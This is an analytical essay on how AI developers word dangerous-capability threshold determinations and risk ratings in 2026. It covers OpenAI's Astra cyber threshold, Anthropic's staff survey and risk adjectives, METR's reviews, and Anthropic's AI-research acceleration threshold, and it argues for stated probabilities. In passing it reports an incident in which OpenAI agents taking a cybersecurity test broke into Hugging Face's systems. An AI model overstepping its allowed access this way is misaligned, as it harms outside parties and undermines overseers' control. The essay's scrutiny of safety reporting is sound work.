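On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, which it said indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, but it published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

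These words indicate only that the chance of a crossing was above some unknown level. The company's reaction suggested that it thought the chance was substantial, but it might reasonably have taken the same steps if the chance were 10 per cent, given the damage such a model could do. A careful reader could have defended almost any figure from 5 to 90 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the phrase accurately in its first sentence but then called it "a designation", as though OpenAI had already placed the model at a level. Readers who saw only the headline would not have learned that the company was unsure.

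On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. This sounds stronger, because a company with evidence of a crossing seems to know more than one that has merely failed to rule it out. However, the post cited no new capability tests, and it later gave 7 August as the date on which OpenAI had determined that Astra "may have" critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI apparently regarded the two phrases as equivalent, so the change of wording probably didn't reflect a change of estimate.

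The actions in that post were more drastic. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. But the possible threshold crossing was only one of the company's two reasons for slowing down. The other was an incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The two-week pause was therefore a poor guide to how likely OpenAI thought a crossing was. One step it tied specifically to the 7 August determination was extending monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools.

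On 1 September, OpenAI changed the wording in *Path to Astra* (2026) to "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", and this time it described its evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. OpenAI planned to release the model soon, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

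A reader could now be sure that OpenAI thought the model had more likely than not crossed the threshold, but not how likely OpenAI thought this was. Kent classed "we believe" with "probable", at about 75 per cent. OpenAI may well have meant 99 per cent, since it wrote further down that its investigation had led it to "conclude" that Astra meets the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated without qualification that the model "meets our Critical threshold".

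Press coverage of the September announcement also confused capability with risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk". OpenAI had called the capability Critical and had written that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

A developer's actions are a poor substitute for a stated likelihood. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and four days later announced that it believed Astra was over the threshold. Anyone using the pauses to judge the probability of a crossing would have lowered their estimate just before that announcement. Actions depend on whether safeguards are ready as well as on what the model can do, so a developer can resume training even as a crossing becomes more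 likely.

Three probabilities would have been much clearer. If OpenAI's assessors had reported a 60 per cent chance on 7 August, the same on 18 August and 97 per cent on 1 September, readers would have known that the assessors' confidence had not changed in the first eleven days and had risen sharply in the next two weeks. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the company knows the real ones.

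### Other wordings for the same position

Some developers have taken precautions without confirming that a model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 without having determined that the model needed them. It said it could not clearly rule out the relevant weapons risks, although it had done so for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

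Both announcements stated outright that the developer had made no finding and was acting as a precaution, which made them clearer on this point than the first one on Astra. But neither included a likelihood, so a reader could not tell whether the developer thought the model was probably over the threshold or probably well short of it.

By 2026, Anthropic routinely took a precautionary approach to the CB-1 threshold. In the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it wrote that its assessments were "consistent with" the model being able to give specific, actionable information, but it did not say directly whether the model crossed the threshold. It also wrote that it applied strong safeguards to all models with these properties. In the card for the more capable Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities.

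"We treat" describes what the company does, and it would be equally true whether the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was 2 per cent or 98 per cent. The switch to "we judge" for Mythos 5.1, and back to "we treat" for Opus 5.5, could therefore reflect a large change in the company's confidence or no change at all. Since the safeguards were much the same throughout, the company had little practical reason to settle whether each model had crossed the threshold.

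Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That is a useful warning, and more candid than a bare "does not cross", but readers can't tell how likely Anthropic thought it was that earlier models had crossed. If the earlier chance was 1 per cent, "much less clear" might mean 5 per cent, and if it was 15 per cent, it might mean 45. The phrase could also mean that the evidence had become weaker while the estimate stayed the same. An outside review by MCNAIR of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that most of the determination depended on the model's failures when experts and non-experts probed it. For example, it had shown poor strategic judgement and had not come up with ideas at an expert's level. Readers told only that the model "falls short of the threshold" would not know that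 the finding depends so heavily on people's opinions of its weaknesses.

According to gentic.news, a news site, Anthropic introduced protective measures for Mythos 5 for both thresholds, including the one it judged the model had not crossed. This makes sense if the chance of a crossing was small but high enough to justify the measures. If readers aren't told that chance, though, the measures seem to contradict the judgment. The site also argues that gaps in measurement bias developers towards concluding "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would correct this.

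Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have an alert threshold, a result chosen in advance that signals that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. In an April 2026 update to its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas of risk. These trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still short of critical, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the change. For example, the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro states that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents.

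An alert has an advantage over "cannot rule out" because it depends on a result that somebody else could in principle reproduce. It also comes earlier, so the developer can prepare before the harder determination is due. But it describes how near a model is to the critical level, and "alert reached, critical level not reached" could accompany a 3 per cent or a 40 per cent chance that the model has crossed that level. Once models routinely set off the alert, it no longer distinguishes between them.

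| Wording | Example | Chance of a crossing that fits it | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | Astra, 7 August | Anything above an unstated level | Proof that the developer could have ruled it out |
| "May meet" | Astra, 18 August | Anything except 0 and 100% | Almost nothing |
| "We treat the model as having" | Mythos 5, CB-1 | Anything | Missing safeguards |
| Alert reached, critical level not reached | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cybersecurity | Below an unstated level | A different test result, or a demonstration of the critical ability |
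| "We now believe" it meets | Astra, 1 September | Above 50% | A demonstration that the model lacks the ability |

### The case for the phrase and the case against it

A developer can say "cannot rule out" before it has established that a model is over the threshold. OpenAI published its first statement the day after reaching its conclusion, and needed another 25 days to establish that Astra was over the threshold. If its policy had required a positive finding before any safeguards applied, it could have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker protection. To act at once under such a policy, it would have had to announce a crossing it had not yet established, which would have damaged its credibility if Astra had turned out to be only High.

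Saying "cannot rule out" also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who is honestly reporting a failure to show that the model is below the threshold. The developer should have to show this before leaving the safeguards off, because a wrong "no" could contribute to a catastrophe, while a wrong "yes" would cost some money and cause some delay.

These are good arguments for acting before the evidence is complete, but they don't justify leaving out the likelihood. OpenAI could have taken all its August precautions and also published an estimate.

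The main objection to the phrase is that no result can prove it wrong. The statement of 7 August was true when later tests showed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it would still have been true if they had shown Astra to be far below it. A probability can be scored against the result. On the Brier score, where lower is better, an estimate of 80 per cent on 7 August would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 once OpenAI confirmed the crossing, and an estimate of 10 per cent would have scored 0.81. After several such cases, outsiders would know whether to trust the company's estimates, although in this case the result came from the company itself. Kent thought that analysts choose expressions like "serious possibility" partly because such wording absolves them of responsibility.

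A developer can also repeat the phrase for years. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by continuing to test, and it reached an answer within a month. Anthropic, by contrast, explained in May 2026 that it had worked on better tests for CB-2 instead of upgrading those for CB-1, because it already applied CB-1 protections by default to new models at the public frontier. This is a defensible use of scarce testers, and the company still hoped to improve the CB-1 tests later, but it shows how a precaution can remove the reason to find out whether it is needed. A year after Opus 4, the public still had no estimate of the probability that Anthropic's models had crossed CB-1.

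Even if the safeguards will stay on either way, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold matters when those safeguards are burdensome. In its posts on Astra, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. These burdens are easy to accept if the chance of a crossing is 80 per cent, but they need to be justified if it is 2 per cent. The people affected, such as a hospital's security team that can't get help with a flaw, can fairly ask to see that justification.

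### Sentences that keep the precaution and add a likelihood

A developer in OpenAI's position on 7 August could have written something like this, with its own figures in place of these invented ones:

"We put the chance that the current version of Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold at 60 per cent (range 30 to 85 per cent). The range is wide because we have only a few days of preliminary tests. We are applying the Critical safeguards now and have paused work on Astra that does not yet meet them. We will publish a new estimate by 1 September, after expert-led tests."

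The revised wording is about as cautious as the original and commits to the same action. It also gives a date, so that a journalist or regulator knows when to ask again, and names a piece of evidence that could change the estimate. Assessors should be able to produce such an estimate overnight, because a range from 30 to 85 per cent doesn't require much precision and the people who decided to pause the work must have had some view of how probable a crossing was.

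Other positions need different sentences.

| Position | Replacement for "we cannot rule out" or "we treat the model as" |
|---|---|
| A crossing is improbable, but not enough to dismiss | "We put the chance that this version crosses CB-2 at 3 per cent (range 1 to 6 per cent). We rule a crossing out only when the whole range is below 1 per cent, so we are applying additional safeguards." |
| A crossing is probable, but nobody has demonstrated it | "We put the chance that this version crosses CB-1 at 85 per cent (range 70 to 95 per cent). We are applying all the CB-1 safeguards and will keep them unless a trial with novices brings the estimate below 5 per cent." |
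| The assessors have no estimate | "Our assessment is inconclusive. We cannot give a probability that this version crosses CB-1, because it scored near the maximum on our tests and nobody has run a trial with novices. We are applying the CB-1 safeguards until one reports." |
| The developer has stopped testing | "We have not assessed whether this version crosses CB-1. We apply the CB-1 safeguards to all our new models by default. Our last estimate, for an earlier model, was 70 per cent." |

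The first of these states the rule-out level, which adds one clause and removes most of the ambiguity in the original phrase. A sensible level is the probability at which the safeguards become worthwhile. The developer should set this level before testing, or it will be tempted to choose whichever level gives the more convenient answer.

The wording for assessors without an estimate follows *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on food risks. Under this guidance, experts who think the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent must report the result as "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown", and describe what they are uncertain about. "Inconclusive" is better than "cannot rule out" here because it makes clear that the assessors can't rule a crossing in either. A developer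 should use "inconclusive" sparingly, since assessors who would be surprised by one of the two answers have an estimate, even if it is only "above 50 per cent".

EFSA's advice on framing suits thresholds less well. To keep general readers from misreading "5 per cent certain", EFSA recommends stating how certain the experts are of the outcome they think more likely, so a 5 per cent chance of harm becomes 95 per cent certainty that the harm won't occur. For a catastrophic threshold, however, this draws attention away from the possibility the safeguards are meant to cover. Giving both figures, with the chance of a crossing first, avoids the misreading without hiding the risk.

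Some evidence also supports stating what is being done about the uncertainty alongside the uncertainty itself. EFSA's guidance describes a study by Frewer and colleagues in which people accepted uncertainty more readily when it came from the scientific process than when it came from a government's failure to act. EFSA infers that admitting uncertainty is less likely to alarm the public if the authorities also explain what they are doing about it. The study was not about AI, and people may trust a company describing its own product less than they trust a regulator. Still, a company worried about publishing "60 per cent" has more reason to describe its safeguards in the next sentence than to leave the number out.

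## Checking that the summary claims no more than the evidence supports

Most directors and journalists read only a report's summary, so a report can mislead them even when its body is careful. Anthropic's February 2026 determination that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research shows how this happens. The company published nearly every stage of the determination, from the staff survey to the executive summary.

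### How sixteen answers became "none"

Most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have counted as evidence that it fell short of an entry-level researcher. On a task about making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup.

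In a survey described in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five respondents who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given inconsistent answers, for instance that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In the results for the whole chapter, it gave the survey's outcome as "0 of 16".

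It was reasonable to query inconsistent answers, but Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. An employee who had answered "unlikely" while imagining too hard a threshold would have been counted without a check, so the follow-up could only lower the number of "yes" answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, adds that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong here, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

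One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which is a good reason to discard the answer but not to count it as a "no". In its Risk Report later that month, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing response as a "no". An accurate summary would have said that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

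Anthropic also left a smaller qualifier out of the Risk Report. The questionnaire asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the report omitted the word "modest". Someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still think large ones would be, so the omission made the "no" sound broader than it was.

### From "not very close" to "far from"

The wording became more certain again between the survey and the executive summary.

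| Where | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| System card, survey results | 11 "unlikely", 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| System card, chapter results | "0 of 16"; the case is "more tenuous than for any previous model" |
| Risk Report, evidence table | "None of the participants believed" the model meets the threshold |
| Risk Report, discussion of capabilities | "not at (or very close to)" full automation; risk "low for the time being" |
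| Risk Report, overall assessment | Risk "very low" |
| Risk Report, executive summary | "far from" full automation; risk "very low" |

"Far from" full automation is a stronger claim than "not very close", which would still allow the model to be moderately close. The phrase does have a source in the body of the Risk Report, where Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "still far from full parity" with what automating all of its AI research would take. But Anthropic ended that sentence by warning that this was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests, and the summary left the warning out.

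The threshold also changed. The survey was about replacing one entry-level researcher, while the Risk Report was about automating all the work needed for research and development in important fields, which is a much higher threshold. Anthropic could consistently think the model was far from the higher threshold while being unsure how close it was to the lower one, as it admitted in the system card. But a reader of the summary would not have known that the main evidence concerned the lower threshold, or that Anthropic thought the model might be getting close to matching entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks.

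Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet a threshold covering systems that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its argument dealt only with full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The median survey respondent estimated a 100 per cent gain in productivity, which is some evidence on acceleration, but Anthropic listed this figure without discussing what it implied for the threshold.

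The risk rating moved from "low" to "very low" within two pages. The text between the two ratings contains the comparison with entry-level researchers, the table of evidence that includes the staff survey, and a passage on safeguards that Anthropic hoped to strengthen later. The company attributed "very low" to the capability limits it had described, but did not explain why they supported "very low" rather than "low".

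### What sixteen opinions can support

The most reassuring answer available in the survey was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The 16 employees would have chosen it unanimously if they all thought the chance was 40 per cent, and also if they all thought it was one in a million.

The number of people who agree doesn't settle this, because they were all judging the same model. When 16 people read one weather forecast and each puts the chance of rain at 40 per cent, it is still 40 per cent. Their agreement would push the probability lower only if they had reached it from different evidence. If each person had started from even odds and arrived at 40 per cent using entirely separate evidence, the combined odds would be

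(0.4 / 0.6)^16 ≈ 0.0015,

or a probability of about 0.15 per cent. If the 16 had only four separate bodies of evidence between them, it would be about 16 per cent. So the same 16 answers could support anything from 0.15 to 40 per cent, depending on how much the respondents' evidence overlapped. Anthropic's respondents came from different parts of the company, which helps, but they all worked for the same employer and answered the same questionnaire.

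Sixteen independent trials would have been better evidence. If Anthropic had tried the model in 16 randomly chosen entry-level research jobs and the model had failed in all of them, the company could have been fairly confident that the model could do fewer than about 17 per cent of such jobs. A model that could do 17 per cent of them would fail all 16 trials only about 5 per cent of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). Even that result would only weakly support "very low".

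The respondents may also have been poor judges of the model. After its earlier trials of AI's effect on software developers, METR was sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI changes their own work, particularly when they must guess the upper limit of a model they have barely used. Anthropic had a sensible reason to survey a broad range of staff and not just heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. But the broader sample probably included more people who had never tested the model's limits. It also makes the productivity estimates hard to compare with those from earlier surveys, which concentrated on heavy users.

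Anthropic could have defended "very low" by adding the missing steps. Suppose its assessors put the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher at 40 per cent. If so, they might think there was a one-in-ten chance that it could also automate everything else, and a one-in-twenty chance that full automation would lead to catastrophe before anyone stopped it. Multiplying these gives

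0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.002,

or 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a calculation like this would have shown readers that the rating depended on the last two figures, for which the survey gave no evidence.

Outside commentators had noticed the weakness in February. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the reliance on an employee survey, though he agreed with releasing the model under the existing safeguards and thought other developers' systems were worse.

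### What METR's separate grades show

METR graded each major claim in three ways. The grade for analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. The grade for adequacy of information covers whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim after considering all the evidence it has, including evidence from elsewhere. It gave these grades to the three steps of the main argument:

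| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the starting point and the conclusion but was not sure that the conclusion followed from the starting point. A single overall grade would have hidden this doubt. If METR had published only "we agree that the risk is very low", Anthropic could have treated it as an endorsement of its report. But METR thought the evidence in the report was inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

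METR agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Whoever signed the summary in February couldn't have had this evidence, so the good outcome doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it made the determination. METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It agreed with that report's rating but called several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents.

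The outside evidence also affected the grades for rigour. METR gives its worst grade, "critical issues", only when a flaw makes it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have graded some flaws as critical if the answers had not reassured it. The grade "significant issues" therefore understates how weak the reasoning was on its own. A board that wants to know whether its staff can produce a sound argument should ask the reviewer to grade the reasoning as if no later evidence existed.

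METR proposed several changes to the survey:

- Add an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 per cent, or let people enter any percentage.
- Survey more people, and report how long each had used the model and with what access.
- Use neutral wording. The questionnaire's title named the safety level at issue, and its key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.
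- Collect other early signs of acceleration, such as how fast training methods are becoming more efficient and how much the company spends on research.

Letting staff give any percentage is the better version of the first proposal, because it would also separate answers of 5 per cent from answers of 45. Either version would show what staff think, which the original form could not do, but neither would make them good judges of small probabilities. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, many people who gave very low figures should have given higher ones. Sixteen answers of "below 1 per cent" would therefore still need some evidence that the people giving them can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance.

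As with METR's October review, Anthropic could redact or veto this one but made no redactions. A veto would have been embarrassing because METR could say at any point that a review was under way. But a reviewer that needs the developer's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism, and outsiders can't check whether it did. METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact future reviews but not veto them.

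The grades above come from the updated version of the review, in which METR rated the information "sufficient" on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey. In the original version, which METR recommends that people read, it counts that sentence as a significant problem. METR did not investigate Anthropic's assumption that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked the expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

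The review was also late. METR officially began on 6 March, after the Risk Report was published, and finished both versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A later correction can improve the next report, but it can't help a director who has already relied on the summary.

### Adjectives without definitions

The Risk Report's executive summary condensed four kinds of catastrophic risk into four ratings:

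| Threat | Anthropic's view of the models | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | No dangerous, coherent goals | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated R&D | "Far from" full automation | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 has high levels of relevant knowledge | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

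Anthropic didn't attach a probability to any of these ratings. "Not negligible" appears to set a minimum, but the reader doesn't know whether a negligible risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anthropic also didn't specify the period the ratings cover. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe before the next Risk Report, due in three to six months, is two to four times as dangerous as a 1 per cent chance per year.

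Automated R&D is the only threat rated "very low" without "but not negligible", so a reader could take it to be the smallest of the four risks. In the body, however, Anthropic wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in the other three, that the probabilities were hard to assess, and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

The rating for novel weapons is the best of the four because it mentions uncertainty separately from the risk. But the sentence below the ratings calls the risks "low for each of our priority threat models", and Anthropic then used that sentence to argue that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, without mentioning the substantial uncertainty.

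The phrase "very low but not negligible" comes, with small variations, from the pilot report quoted earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). In its summary of an outside review, METR (2025) explained the phrase as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk", but "significant" is also undefined. In the full review, METR agreed that the risk "is low", where Anthropic had written "very low", and outside readers can't tell whether METR disagreed slightly or just left out "very". Anthropic later used the phrase again to describe the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

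Readers also can't tell from the adjectives how much a risk has changed. When the company raised its misalignment rating in August, Axios could report only that the risks were still low but not as low as before. The change might have been from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, or from 0.1 to 5 per cent. In the same month, according to The Next Web, Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because it had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a board that had accepted the risk in February would have to guess how far the original rating understated it.

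Developers have understandable reasons for preferring adjectives to numbers. Colleagues who would never agree on a number can all accept "very low", and nobody has to defend a figure for an event that has never happened. The company also avoids publishing a percentage that a journalist or lawyer could quote. But readers can't compare an adjective with another company's rating, weigh it against the cost of a safeguard, or later work out whether it was right. They also don't learn that the experts disagreed, which may be more important than the rating.

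In a footnote to the sabotage section, Anthropic explained that a "very large increase" in the likelihood of catastrophe meant, for example, a proportional rise of 50 per cent or more. It could have added a similar note for "very low". A company that finds a single figure too precise could define the label as a range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next six months", and record any assessors who put the risk outside that range.

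A more accurate summary of the February determination could have been almost as short: "We judge that Opus 4.6 cannot yet fully automate AI research. Our automated tests no longer settle the question, so we rely mainly on a staff survey about whether it could replace an entry-level researcher, which is a lower bar. At first, 11 of 16 respondents thought this unlikely. After follow-up, 15 did, and the other did not directly answer." The assessors should then state their own probability, since readers can't get it from the survey.

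The August report had the same problem as the February one. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections in the text but left its conclusions unchanged. A reviewer who reads only for factual errors will miss this, because each sentence can be accurate by itself.

### Before signing the summary

- Put the summary's sentence next to the matching sentence in the body and the raw result. If the summary is stronger, change it or add the evidence that justifies the difference.
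- Check that the threshold is the same at every stage. Evidence about replacing a junior researcher does not settle whether a model could dramatically accelerate a whole field.
- Look for lost qualifiers, such as "modest", "within three months" or "we have low confidence in this".
- Work out the most alarming probability that the evidence allows. If every respondent could have meant 49 per cent, the survey alone cannot support "very low".
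- Print survey counts from before and after any follow-up, and report missing answers as missing.
- Give every risk adjective a range and a period, or replace it with them.
- Ask the people who ran the tests whether they would sign the summary without the rest of the report attached.

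## Reporting one determination to boards, regulators, investors and the public

A developer usually has to report the same determination in board papers, reports to regulators and a system card, and in a prospectus if the company is about to sell shares. Different people tend to draft each document. The best protection against contradiction is a core statement of a few sentences that appears word for word in all of them, with extra detail for each audience. Anthropic had no such statement for its AI research threshold in autumn 2026. Readers could conclude that the company had not met the threshold, was about to meet it, or had already met it, depending on which document they read.

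### What each audience has to decide

Directors decide whether to release a model, delay it or pay for more evidence. They can ask to see everything the assessors saw, so their main constraint is time. They need to know how likely a mistake is, how serious it would be, where the assessors disagree and when they must decide. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a risk report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so directors may read the report about a month before they read the reviewers' comments. The company hopes that future outside reviews will be finished before the board's.

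A regulator checks whether the developer has kept to the law and to its own framework, and may intervene if it hasn't. It needs the evidence as well as the conclusion, because otherwise it has to either accept the developer's assurance or try to force disclosure. Anthropic had assured Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the models' behaviour in that summer's cybersecurity incidents. He replied in a letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs.

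A crossing of the research threshold could move the share price either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core business plan, without which the company expected to lose to its rivals. To a shareholder, then, a crossing may mean that the plan is working, but also that new security costs, delayed releases and closer attention from governments will follow. Investors need to know which commitments the determination triggers and what those could cost. They won't get this from a headline such as Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, whose accompanying summary began with the revenue, the loss and $895.4 billion of computing commitments and mentioned "new AI safety text" at the end.

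Members of the public decide whether to trust the company, whether to use its products and what to ask of politicians. Most will hear about the determination from a journalist, so they need a sentence that makes sense when quoted alone.

### Anthropic's research threshold, August to November 2026

The research threshold covers either models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or a doubled pace of progress, and the second part caused the trouble. To meet that part, the July text of Anthropic's policy requires the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities progressing at double each of two rates: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also plausibly owe much to automated research and seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

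In its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic determined that it had not met the threshold, but with less confidence than before. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

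*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic was less sure in the private one. In the public version, it described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

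METR was right about this, because "less than two" covers both 1.1 and 1.97, which warrant very different levels of concern. Suppose the estimate is 1.97 and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, with errors in either direction equally likely on a ratio scale. The chance that the true factor is above 2 is then about 48 per cent. It would be somewhat lower if, as Anthropic believed, the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate but left out that, on these assumptions, the true factor was almost as likely to be above 2 as below it.

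In its 1 September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and described the model's effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends". That description is reassuring only if the trend itself is, because when progress is speeding up, a model that is on trend can still bring the company closer to the threshold.

Anthropic next addressed investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, it admitted that this had happened in the past and added that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold.

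On 5 November, METR published two documents. In the review already mentioned, METR considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, although the risk from them was low. The other document was a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than the review, concluding from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works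 at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Zinner, the company wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The card also included METR's summary of its September tests, although METR had already published its better-informed assessment when the card appeared. On its website, METR directs readers of the summary to the newer assessment.

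The next day, Anthropic filed a second amendment to the prospectus, saying it had now determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

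### Whether the statements agree

| Date | Document | What it concerns | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | The company's pace and its models up to 15 July | Not met |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | The company's pace in the near future | "May imminently meet" |
| 5 November | METR's review | The models of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | One released model | Not met, but uncertain |
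| 10 November | Second amendment | Expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress | Met |

The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, as Zinner also concludes. A company can expect its next models to double the pace of progress even if its newest released model has not done so. The word "expect" in the policy covers this case. That wording makes sense because the research behind test scores is months old by the time they show that progress has sped up, so a company that waited for the scores would apply its precautions late. But readers had to work out that the statements were consistent from two documents that most of them would never open.

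*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the card's treatment of this threat under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Saying that one model has not met a threshold about the company's pace is at best an awkward answer, because several models and thousands of people contribute to that pace. Readers mainly want to know whether the company has met the threshold.

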